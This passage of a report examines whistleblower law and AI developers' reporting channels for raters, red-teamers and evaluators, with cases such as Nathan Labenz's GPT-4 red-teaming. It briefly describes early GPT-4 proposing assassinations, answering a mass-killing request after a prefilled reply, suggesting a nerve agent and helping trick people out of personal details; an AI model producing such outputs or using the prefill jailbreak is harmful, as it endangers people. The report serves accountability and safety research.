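The British rule covers the most relevant subjects. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids a term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. If the problem is mainly another company's conduct, the worker may report it to that company, so a rater at an outsourcing firm could write to the developer.

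Section 43J applies only to agreements "between a worker and his employer" (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024). For agency workers, the Act treats whoever largely sets their terms as the employer, who may sometimes be the client. An access agreement between a developer and an evaluation organisation is a contract between two companies, so section 43J does not cover it. A researcher's own employment contract could not stop her from making a protected disclosure, but the developer could still enforce the access agreement against her organisation.

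Disclosures to the press face further tests. A tribunal must consider whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else, and an outsourcing firm nearly always owes its client one. In *43J*, the whistleblowing charity Protect calls section 43J an important protection but "not a magic bullet".

EU law goes furthest in overriding the contract itself. Under Article 24, printed in *Protection measures* (2020), no agreement, policy or condition of employment, including an arbitration agreement signed before any dispute, may waive or limit a reporter's rights. Article 21 adds that people who report under the directive do not breach any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The same applies to trade secrets if the person meets the directive's conditions. According to EUR-Lex's *Directive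 (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the protective measures can also cover the organisation a reporter works for, a protection the evaluator's employer lacks under section 43J. The report must still concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, public health or consumer protection, though an act that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of those rules also counts.

### Dangers that break no law

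Suppose the rater who saw the painkiller advice wants to tell a health regulator. In Britain, danger to health is enough for protection if the rater counts as a worker and the regulator is on the official list for such matters. In the EU, the rater would look for a breach of product safety or consumer law, and might well find one. In the United States, the securities and contracting rules do not apply, and the trade secrets immunity requires a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers a rater whose suspicion is mistaken, but not one who honestly believes the advice is legal, even if they also believe it will hurt people.

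In a more serious example from LawAI, a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, a statute that protects only reports of illegality does not protect the tester who warns the government. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would narrow this gap and stop contracts from waiving its protection.

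Protecting only reports of illegal conduct has some merit, because the law gives everyone a fixed standard, while thousands of raters will judge "danger" differently. In most industries this limit does little harm because safety law is detailed and a serious hazard usually breaks some part of it. AI has fewer such rules, so the same limit leaves more reports of serious hazards unprotected.

### The UK plan of November 2026

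Britain is about to restrict NDAs further, though mostly for other reasons. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 24 November 2026, in *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, that from January victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, whatever they have signed. Employers will also be unable to use new agreements with workers to stop people from speaking about harassment they experience or see at work.

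This changes very little for safety concerns about AI. The workplace measure covers only harassment and discrimination, and the consultation paper behind it, the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), expressly excludes NDAs that protect trade secrets and sensitive commercial information. The measure does not apply to agreements already signed. It also does not cover the self-employed, though the consultation asked whether it should, and the government has promised next steps for freelancers in 2027. Moran, who had pressed the prime minister on the subject, complains that reform keeps protecting one section of society at a time. She wants to ban lawyers from drafting such clauses in any civil case.

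According to the consultation paper, a bill then before parliament would free direct witnesses of crime, as well as victims, to speak about it despite a confidentiality agreement. A rater in Britain who watched a chatbot produce illegal images of children might argue that this made them a witness. A court would have to decide whether seeing a model's output is enough.

In a lecture, former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams called for protection for AI insiders and for a UK NDA ban that covers existing agreements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Her own severance agreement, and an interim arbitration ruling that Meta obtained under it, prevent her from discussing her memoir about the company. Meta says the book contains false claims. The dispute shows that companies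 sometimes enforce these contracts, and that arbitration can be a quick way to do it.

### One clause, drafted twice

A company can write the exception into the contract without waiting for any of these laws. Both clauses below are invented, but the first resembles what many platforms use.

> The Contractor shall keep confidential all information about the Project, including task content, model outputs, guidelines and the identity of any Client, and shall not disclose it outside the Platform during or after the Project.

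The second starts with the same words and then adds a carve-out.

> Nothing in this or any other agreement about the Project prevents the Contractor from reporting in good faith a suspected breach of law, or a risk that a model will seriously harm someone, whether or not it breaks a law. The Contractor may report without permission to the Client's safety address, a responsible public authority or a lawyer. The report may include item numbers and outputs, but no more confidential information than the recipient needs to understand the risk. The Client has signed this paragraph and will not sue over such a report.

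Under the first clause, the rater who spots the painkiller dose may tell only the supervisor in the chat channel. Under the second, the rater can send the item number and the answer to the developer that same afternoon. Posting the conversation online or selling the guidelines to a competitor breaches both clauses.

Many American contracts have a carve-out that falls between these two. In *New Federal Trade Secret Statute Requires Important Updates to Contracts and Policies*, the law firm Fisher Phillips suggests wording that lets people report possible violations of law to any governmental authority and refers them to the trade secrets immunity. This wording satisfies the statute, but it would not help the rater with the painkiller dose, who is not reporting a violation and wants to write to a company.

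The longer clause has drawbacks. Somebody has to staff the safety address, and people will argue over what "seriously harm" means and send in many false alarms. A red-teamer could tell an authority that a model gives out weapons instructions, but would have to think hard about whether to attach them. The address also has to work for raters who do not know the client's name, so the platform would need to supply one that does not reveal it. The clause's last sentence is probably the hardest part to obtain, because a platform can give up only its own right to sue, and the developer would have to agree to give up its right too.

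## Whether AI companies' own reporting channels are open to outsiders

A rater who wants to warn a developer needs a channel that accepts reports from non-employees, and OpenAI has one. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which on a plain reading includes a freelancer on a rating platform. The freelancer could easily miss this, because OpenAI (2026) announced the policy in a post that mentions only employees, and the policy itself uses the word "employees" when it explains how the handling of a safety concern ends.

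### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, for example through fraud, harassment or deliberate violation of a safety policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that an OpenAI product could harm customers, third parties or society. The painkiller advice is a safety concern, since it can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule.

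| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager or OpenAI contact, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussions or, at any time, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No time limit |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A notice when the review ends, with no time limit |
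| Question asked | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who decides | An investigator, who agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager | Compliance and subject experts, who may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |

OpenAI's compliance team checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. On the safety track, it checks whether the appropriate people have made the decision or are making it, but does not rule on whether the model is dangerous. If they have or are, the matter can end there. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

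That limit is sensible in some ways, because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule researchers on technical questions, and many safety disputes are honest disagreements. The process offers little to an employee who has already lost an argument about a launch. It may suit a rater better, because raters often know something that nobody in charge does. If the people responsible for the model have never heard about the painkiller advice, Compliance has a reason to pass the report on.

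The missing deadline is harder to defend, because the chatbot may repeat the advice every day during the review. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for not promising any communication with reporters. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the new deadlines but does not mention that they apply only to misconduct. It calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and counts 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations as at least partly met. But it finds no right of appeal, no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal and the executives, and nothing that makes the promise against retaliation legally enforceable. A freelancer whose only contract is with a platform would have even less to rely on in court.

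The Integrity Line lets Compliance reply to people who file reports without learning who they are, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. A rater could still be identified by the item number, because the supplier presumably keeps a record of who rated each item. OpenAI needs that number to find the output, so a rater who leaves it out to stay anonymous may make the report impossible to check.

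### The footnote and the supplier code

A footnote in the policy asks members of the extended workforce to go to their "primary employer first" if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". This is reasonable if a supervisor at an outsourcing firm is harassing someone, because the firm can discipline the supervisor. It would be a bad rule for concerns about a dangerous model, because the firm would decide whether to tell its own client something unwelcome.

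The footnote is attached to a sentence about misconduct, and its examples are also about misconduct, so it probably does not apply to safety concerns. But it refers to "concerns" without qualification, so a worker who reads it quickly could well conclude that all concerns go to the employer first.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated on 15 October 2026, forbids suppliers to "prevent or discourage any person from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI" or to a government authority. The code covers annotation, red-teaming and model evaluation, among other services. It gives the Integrity Line's address for concerns about OpenAI-related work and requires suppliers to open their own channels to subcontracted and platform workers. It also forbids suppliers to conceal "safety-relevant defects" or to make workers hide concerns to meet targets.

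Its ban on retaliation is narrower. It protects people who raise good-faith concerns about violations of law or of the code, and a dangerous chatbot answer may violate neither. A platform that dropped a rater for reporting the painkiller advice could argue that it had complied with the code. The Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation over safety concerns, but it also says that the extended workforce may be covered by their employer's policies instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI would also have trouble noticing if a platform quietly stopped sending someone work.

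Workers may never hear about these channels. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to communicate the code to "all relevant personnel" and obtain a formal acknowledgement. But a platform that refers only to "the client" cannot give raters a document with OpenAI's name on it without revealing who the client is. It could avoid this by giving every rater the codes of all its customers, or it could decide that raters are not "relevant personnel" and not give them the code.

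### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic has published a whistleblowing policy that covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. Separate policies cover other misconduct, and Anthropic had not published them when AIWI reviewed this one. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members" but also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel. AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify how far the policy covered these groups and the extended workforce. The February 2026 version also encourages vendors and contractors to report.

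Reports can be anonymous. They go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer.

Anthropic's statements differ on whom it protects when they report concerns. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy protected contractors, research collaborators and vendors with access to its systems, and that contractors faced no limitations compared with employees. But the public summary that Anthropic updated in July 2026 describes three internal channels for its employees, with confidentiality so that "employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation", and that sentence mentions only employees. Both statements could be true if an unpublished policy covers outsiders, but a cautious contractor would want to see that policy.

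The painkiller advice falls outside the scaling policy anyway. For other problems, Anthropic offers the public a form for security vulnerabilities, a bug bounty and an email address where users can report safety issues. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is for people who test Anthropic's systems solely to find vulnerabilities, which doesn't describe someone hired to score a chatbot's tone. The rater could write to the users' address, but only as a customer, without any of the promises Anthropic makes to staff. Anthropic also has a code for vendors, which it describes as dealing with legal compliance, labour rights, sourcing and privacy. That description does not mention a reporting channel.

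### Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored AI developers' whistleblowing policies on many criteria, each out of 10. The two that matter most to outsiders are whom the policy protects and how easily those people can access it.

| Developer | Protected people | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 0 |
| Google | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 10 |
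| Meta | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |

The companies with the widest coverage had made their policies hard to access. This secrecy hurts outsiders more than staff, because a rater in Nairobi cannot look up an unpublished policy on the company's internal network as an employee can.

Anthropic's zero for access predates the publication of its policy, and OpenAI's 3 for coverage predates its current policy. OpenAI's score was always a poor guide for contractors, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already named extended workers, which AIWI counted among its strengths. The Future of Life Institute's standard also asks companies to cover former employees, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers, but OpenAI had reported covering only current employees and contractors. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave no developer better than a B for governance and accountability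 as a whole.

Google told the institute that it protected contractors, suppliers and vendors, though contractors had fewer channels than current employees. It also said it had firm deadlines, and that whistleblowers could go to a regulator or another outside party if it missed them. The institute nevertheless gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months, so it evidently did not rely on Google's answer alone. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page calling on developers to publish their policies, cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that ranked Google in the bottom three.

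xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private. Amazon has a web form, in several languages, for complaints about human rights and the environment. It accepts anonymous reports and promises not to tolerate retaliation for those made in good faith. Someone worried about a chatbot's medical advice would have to present it as a human rights problem.

### The four people try the channels

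If the freelance rater can work out that OpenAI is the client, she can report the painkiller advice to the Integrity Line. Compliance will receive the report and must notify her when the review ends, however long that takes. If the client is Anthropic, she can write to the address provided for users. If she never learns who the client is, she can report the advice only to the platform she works through.

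The employee of the outsourcing firm probably knows who the client is, and may have signed something about the client's supplier code when he joined. If his team leader told raters to pass answers that the guidelines reject so that the team met its target, that would be misconduct at the supplier. Under OpenAI's footnote, he would report it to the firm that set the target. The supplier code lets him report directly to OpenAI instead, where he could expect an acknowledgement within two business days. Anthropic's scaling policy would rarely cover a problem like this.

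The researcher at an independent evaluator may not be "providing services" to OpenAI, especially if her organisation has declined payment. The supplier code covers partners and mentions model evaluation, so she can probably use the Integrity Line, but an evaluator that values its independence may not want to call itself a supplier. Anthropic's channel suits her better than it suits the other three, because it is meant for concerns such as the company releasing a model without the safeguards it promised. Her report would go to the officer in charge of the policy she believes the company has broken, and AIWI's account gives no deadline for an answer.

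In practice, she would probably first call her contact at the developer, who may now be warier of such calls. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch leads AIWI and is arguing against self-regulation, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have a reason to say less to evaluators.

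Whether the engineer at the cloud partner can use OpenAI's channel depends on which part of the business he is working for. When his company rents servers to OpenAI, it is a supplier, and he can use the Integrity Line. When it sells other businesses access to OpenAI's model, it acts more like a reseller, and the policy does not mention resellers' staff. He may do both kinds of work. Anthropic's invitation to vendors leaves him with the same uncertainty, and covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Even Microsoft's channel for staff concerns about the use of its technology is aimed at its customers, not at developers.

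### Evidence that outsiders use these channels

There is very little public information about what happens to reports made through these channels. AIWI compared six developers and found that none published the outcomes of reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from contractors or whether any led to a fix. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has informally told METR something about how much its reporting system is used, and has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy.

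AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers, including contractors. Many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. AIWI says that AI employees suspect a report would be useless, or even a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. People with a bad experience are more likely to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so these interviews can't show how common such fears are. But employees can at least learn about a channel from their manager or at induction, so raters probably don't know more than they do.

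In September, OpenAI introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the framework as a way to report safety issues internally. It might eventually produce better evidence, because a later report that credits a rater's message would show that at least one rater's warning reached OpenAI.

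## Testers and raters who raised concerns without an agreed route

In 2022, two years before OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, an outside tester who was worried about one of its models had to work out for himself how to reach someone in charge. He says OpenAI removed him from the project because of how he did it.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. OpenAI gave Waymark early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public release. Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to its red team. He described what followed in a November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and more fully in a recording that 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, included in its podcast. Both sources give OpenAI's side only as Labenz reports it.

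Labenz tested the model for about 80 hours a week for two months, without pay. OpenAI had trained the first version purely to satisfy users, and it attempted whatever he asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leading AI figures and named some. OpenAI then gave him a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests. This version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but complied when he typed the start of a willing reply for it. OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the failure, so he offered them screenshots.

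Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4, but he was worried about its successors because the models' abilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, and whether OpenAI had a plan for stronger models. The team replied politely that it could not tell him. By his account, testers were there to test and everything else was under "total lockdown".

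He then warned the team that he would have to tell someone outside it. The team didn't forbid this or suggest whom to tell, so he described the model to a few friends in AI safety and asked them what to do. They advised him to go to OpenAI's board and put him in touch with a member. The member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns.

Soon afterwards, the red team's organisers called him, said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and ended his participation. Another red-teamer he had consulted had reported him, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful model would speed up competition between developers. The board member wrote that he was said to be guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

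OpenAI had a reasonable complaint, since Labenz had told outsiders what an unreleased model could do. But he did so to find out where to report his concern, and he would not have needed his friends' advice if OpenAI had given red-teamers a contact on the board. A board member who has not tried the model lacks information relevant to decisions about it, so his concern would also fit OpenAI's current safety track, which covers whether decision-makers are sufficiently informed.

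Labenz later wrote to OpenAI that telling red-teamers so little would eventually radicalise some of them. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. He came to think the company was more serious about safety than he had feared, partly because it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen.

One problem he reported went unfixed for a year. He had submitted a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal details, and the model complied. After each update he tried the same prompt, found that it still worked and wrote to OpenAI again, and each time OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. In November 2023, a new version refused the prompt but still complied with a subtler one.

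He kept the story to himself for about a year. One reason was that OpenAI's website featured Waymark as a customer, and he did not want to damage the relationship. He also admits that his memory of the board meeting may have changed because he has recalled it so often.

### What other GPT-4 red-teamers told the Financial Times

Most of the red team had a shorter, calmer experience. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 experts OpenAI had hired. Those interviewed had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour.

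Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. Using plug-ins, which connect the model to outside sources, it also found somewhere to make the agent. OpenAI used his findings to prevent such answers before releasing the model. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, was surprised by how detailed the model's advice on cyberattacks was, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer. Many of the interviewees called OpenAI's assessment rigorous. Roya Pakzad was less satisfied because she still found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias.

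These testers had an agreed route for reporting the faults OpenAI had asked them to find. It seems to have worked fairly well, but it was less useful for wider questions. Several testers worried about connecting models to the internet and other services, which was a product decision rather than a fault in an answer. OpenAI said it had tested plug-ins before launch. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist crime, wanted a public ledger of incidents caused by language models, like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud.

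Labenz had the same route as the others for reporting faults but, unlike them, he spent more than 600 hours on the model and asked about OpenAI's plans. A tester with 20 hours and a list of subjects to cover might never have asked.

### The Appen raters who wrote to Congress

The raters of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had no project team to argue with. Ed Stackhouse, a rater for ten years, worked on Google's products through Appen. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he describes getting two or three minutes for tasks that needed ten minutes to check the facts. A rater who took too long, or handed back too many tasks, could be locked out of the system and lose days or weeks of paid work.

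*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) cites documents showing deadlines as short as three minutes, on subjects that included medication doses. Under the guidelines, raters did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging whether an answer was helpful. Google replied that some of these workers may have been judging tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that it had other ways of checking facts. It also disputed that AI automatically flagged slow raters. Google may well have had better checks elsewhere, but the raters could not tell, because they did not know where their ratings went.

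The raters' only way to reach Google was a comments box on each task. In *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), the Alphabet Workers Union also blamed confidentiality agreements for discouraging raters from speaking. On 15 May 2023, with help from other union members, Stackhouse wrote to a Senate subcommittee that was about to question Sam Altman on AI regulation. He warned that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, put the letter into the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists it at page 1,481.

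On 31 May, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, citing "business conditions". They had recently received emails offering bonuses for longer hours. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), they received an unsigned confidentiality agreement minutes before the dismissal. On 14 June, the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. The charge named Google and Appen as joint employers and alleged retaliation for organising. Nine days later, Appen told all six raters that it would reinstate them with back pay.

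That was a quick success, but not a ruling that anyone had retaliated. The docket for NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) lists the case as open and shows no decision or settlement. Google said it was "simply not the employer" and that the dispute was between Appen and the workers.

The charge also depended on the raters having acted together as workers. Stackhouse's letter combined a warning about Bard with a complaint about working conditions, and the law protected organising over those conditions. If he had written alone about a wrong dosage, with no complaint about his job, he might not have been able to use this route. Michelle Curtis, another of the six, thought she would not have been reinstated if she had acted alone.

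The letter's effect on the product is harder to find. Stackhouse was still describing the same time limits in September 2023, when he drove to Washington to speak to lawmakers. That month, members of Congress wrote to nine AI companies, including Google, about the treatment of data workers. Their letter, published by Sen. Markey's office (2023), cited a post the union had made on the day of the Senate hearing. In October, workers and civil society groups complained in a letter hosted by TechEquity Collaborative (2023) that the companies had not answered adequately.

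The reinstated raters got less than a year of further work for Google. In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all its contracts with the company on 19 March. The Alphabet Workers Union estimated in *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) that this would affect at least 2,000 people. Google said it wanted to make its supplier operations more efficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. The union did not call the decision retaliation in its announcement.

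### Formal complaints at Accenture and GlobalLogic

Some Google raters did use a formal route. In 2023, Accenture had a team in the United States writing model answers for Bard, and briefly reassigned them to review obscene and violent prompts. Alba reported that one team member complained to Accenture's human resources department. The project then ended abruptly for the American team, while some of their counterparts in Manila carried on. Accenture declined to comment, and the timing alone does not prove that the complaint was the cause. But colleagues who saw this could easily have concluded that if one person complained, everyone could lose the work.

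A later case involves GlobalLogic, which had about 1,400 raters on a Google contract in 2025, according to The Nation (2025). In February, GlobalLogic dismissed Ricardo Levario, a prominent union organiser there, who had continued to use the company's internal forums after it restricted them. HR Grapevine (2025) reported his claim that the dismissal came days after he filed a whistleblower complaint. Google again answered that the supplier was the employer.

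Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, described a labour complaint that accused GlobalLogic's owner, Hitachi, of illegally stopping raters from discussing their pay and of firing one of them. The complaint concerns pay and organising rather than faults in Gemini, but it matters to safety because raters who are forbidden to compare their wages will probably also hesitate to compare strange answers from the model. GlobalLogic also laid off more than 200 raters that year, as Deccan Herald reported, citing Wired. Layoffs on that scale make it hard to tell whether any one person lost work for speaking up.

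In April 2026, the NLRB ruled against Google in a different case about who employs such workers. It found that Google and Accenture were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts and had to bargain with their union. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) notes that Google can now contest this in court. If the ruling survives, a client will find it harder to answer a worker's complaint by saying that the supplier is responsible. The ruling does not cover whether a client must listen to warnings about a model.

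### The artists who opened up Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. They were among about 300 artists OpenAI had offered early access to. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues said OpenAI had promised them roles as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They complained that they were doing unpaid work for a company worth $150 billion, that OpenAI had to approve everything they wanted to share, and that the programme was mostly publicity.

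The protesters named no safety fault in their letter. In a later statement, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024) called the scheme "safety taped" and full of legal and creative limits, which suggests that the protesters wanted fewer restrictions on Sora. Their protest may have created some risk, because they let anyone use Sora while OpenAI was still using the preview to stop it from producing illegal content, misinformation and videos of real people. The risk was fairly small because, as Goldman (2024) explained in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, they had shared access to the tool and not the model itself. OpenAI could therefore shut off access, and did so after three hours and 217 videos.

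The artists' obligations are in dispute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* reported that they only had to keep confidential details private during development. Another tester wrote in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that the terms were more than fair. He said he could use Sora for free, did not have to report bugs and could publish his work if he respected intellectual property. That freedom to publish is hard to reconcile with the protesters' statement that OpenAI approved every output.

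OpenAI suspended access for all the artists, said that participation was voluntary, and promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events. It released Sora about two weeks later. The protest drew press coverage, but there is no sign that it changed the product.

One part of the complaint does bear on safety. If testers need the developer's approval to share anything, the developer can stop them from showing the public a dangerous output. The writer at Tom's Guide thought early testers should save their criticism until the product is live. That is fair advice for criticism of artistic quality, but a tester who finds a danger should report it before release, when the developer can still fix it.

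### Where each case broke down

The three best-documented cases failed at different stages.

| Stage | Labenz | Appen raters | Sora artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Weak safeguards, and no visible plan for stronger models | Too little time to check answers | No safety fault identified |
| Being free to speak | Not to anyone outside OpenAI | Discouraged by confidentiality agreements, the union said | Not about confidential details before release |
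| Having someone to tell | A team that would not discuss plans, then a board member he reached through friends | A comments box, then Congress | The programme's staff |
| Being protected | Removed from the red team | Dismissed, then reinstated | Gave up their access knowingly |
| Getting an answer | Thanks, then a promise to do some things differently | Jobs back, but no change to the time limits by September | Access suspended and a public statement |

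Labenz's attempt to raise his concern failed at the third stage. He could easily reach people at OpenAI, but those who would talk to him could not discuss his question, and nobody had told him who could. So he consulted outsiders, and the team removed him for it, which gave the board member a reason to stop talking to him.

For the raters, too, the first failure came at the third stage, but much further from the developer. A comments box can carry a warning about one answer, but it is a poor place to explain that the deadlines make thousands of answers unreliable, particularly when writing the comment uses up some of the three minutes. After the raters went to Congress, the fourth stage failed too, though Appen reversed the dismissals nine days after the union filed its charge. The raters did not get an answer about Bard.

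The Sora protest stopped at the first stage because it was about pay and publicity rather than safety. A good safety channel would probably have redirected the artists to someone who handled those issues.

If Levario's account is right, he found a route, but his case broke down at the fourth stage. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were employees, but what Mikita Balesni says he was told about speaking too much to outside organisations resembles what Labenz heard four years earlier.

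### The people who kept quiet

All of these people are known because they spoke up, as are the Sama workers in Kenya and Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who went public about an image generator. The public record therefore cannot show how often concerns go unreported. It would look the same whether the roughly 30 people in the table were the only outsiders who ever had a serious complaint or another 3,000 had one and said nothing, in which case about one in a hundred spoke up.

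These cases are also a skewed sample. Labenz owned part of a company, could afford two months without pay and had friends who knew a board member. Stackhouse had a union. The artists had reputations that did not depend on OpenAI. A freelance rater with none of these advantages is less likely to speak up, and less likely to attract a reporter's attention if she does.

Successful reports are also missing from these cases. When a tester warns a developer and the developer fixes the fault, neither has much reason to tell anyone. White's nerve agent case is known only because a journalist asked. The cases may therefore make reporting look more dangerous than it usually is, but they also leave out people who stayed silent because of the danger. A better estimate of the risk would require a survey of everyone who worked on a model, including those who never complained.

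A case can go unreported even when a journalist questions the tester directly. The Financial Times listed Labenz among the red-teamers it interviewed in April 2023, but its article does not mention his removal, which he made public seven months later.

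## Who is protected under US and UK law

A court usually won't consider a reported danger until the person who lost work after reporting it shows that the law covers someone in their position and binds the company that punished them. Suppose the rater who reported the painkiller dose was right about the medicine, wrote to the correct authority, and has an email in which the platform admits dropping her for it. If the statute protects only employees and she is a freelancer, a judge can still dismiss her claim without considering whether the chatbot's answer was dangerous.

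The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, protects people who report shareholder fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Many of the complainants had worked for a private subsidiary of a public company rather than the public company itself, a gap in coverage that Congress closed in 2010.

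The second argument can be harder than the first for people outside a frontier developer. Most whistleblower laws stop an employer from punishing its own staff, but a developer that cuts off an outside researcher's access is punishing someone else's employee.

### California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the section does not cover contractors, whom frontier developers often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations, or reports of dangers that break no law.

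Someone whose contract calls them a contractor may still legally be an employee. Under California's "ABC test", a company that treats someone as a contractor must generally show that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade in that kind of work. A rating platform could struggle to meet the second requirement, because selling raters' work is its usual business. A freelance rater in California may therefore be an employee without knowing it. But some professions are exempt from the test, and she would have to win any dispute over her employment status before anyone considered her report.

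An employee of an outsourcing firm is in a better position. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a California appeal court held that section 1102.5 also covers reports of lawbreaking by third parties, so it can protect an employee who reports the firm's client to a regulator. It is less certain to protect a report made to the client, since the recipients it lists are government bodies and people inside the employee's own company. The employee might also argue that the developer is a joint employer. Because of that risk, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) suggests that developers check their contractors' practices as well as their own.

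SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, could have closed both gaps. In July 2025, the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A separate clause barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk-assessment organisations, or their employees, from warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. That clause did not cover retaliation, so a developer could still have declined to work with the organisation again.

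The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to the definition. They argued that if one law called contractors "employees", companies would later face disputes over whether contractors were employees for other purposes too. They proposed the term "covered person" instead, which would include both employees and contractors.

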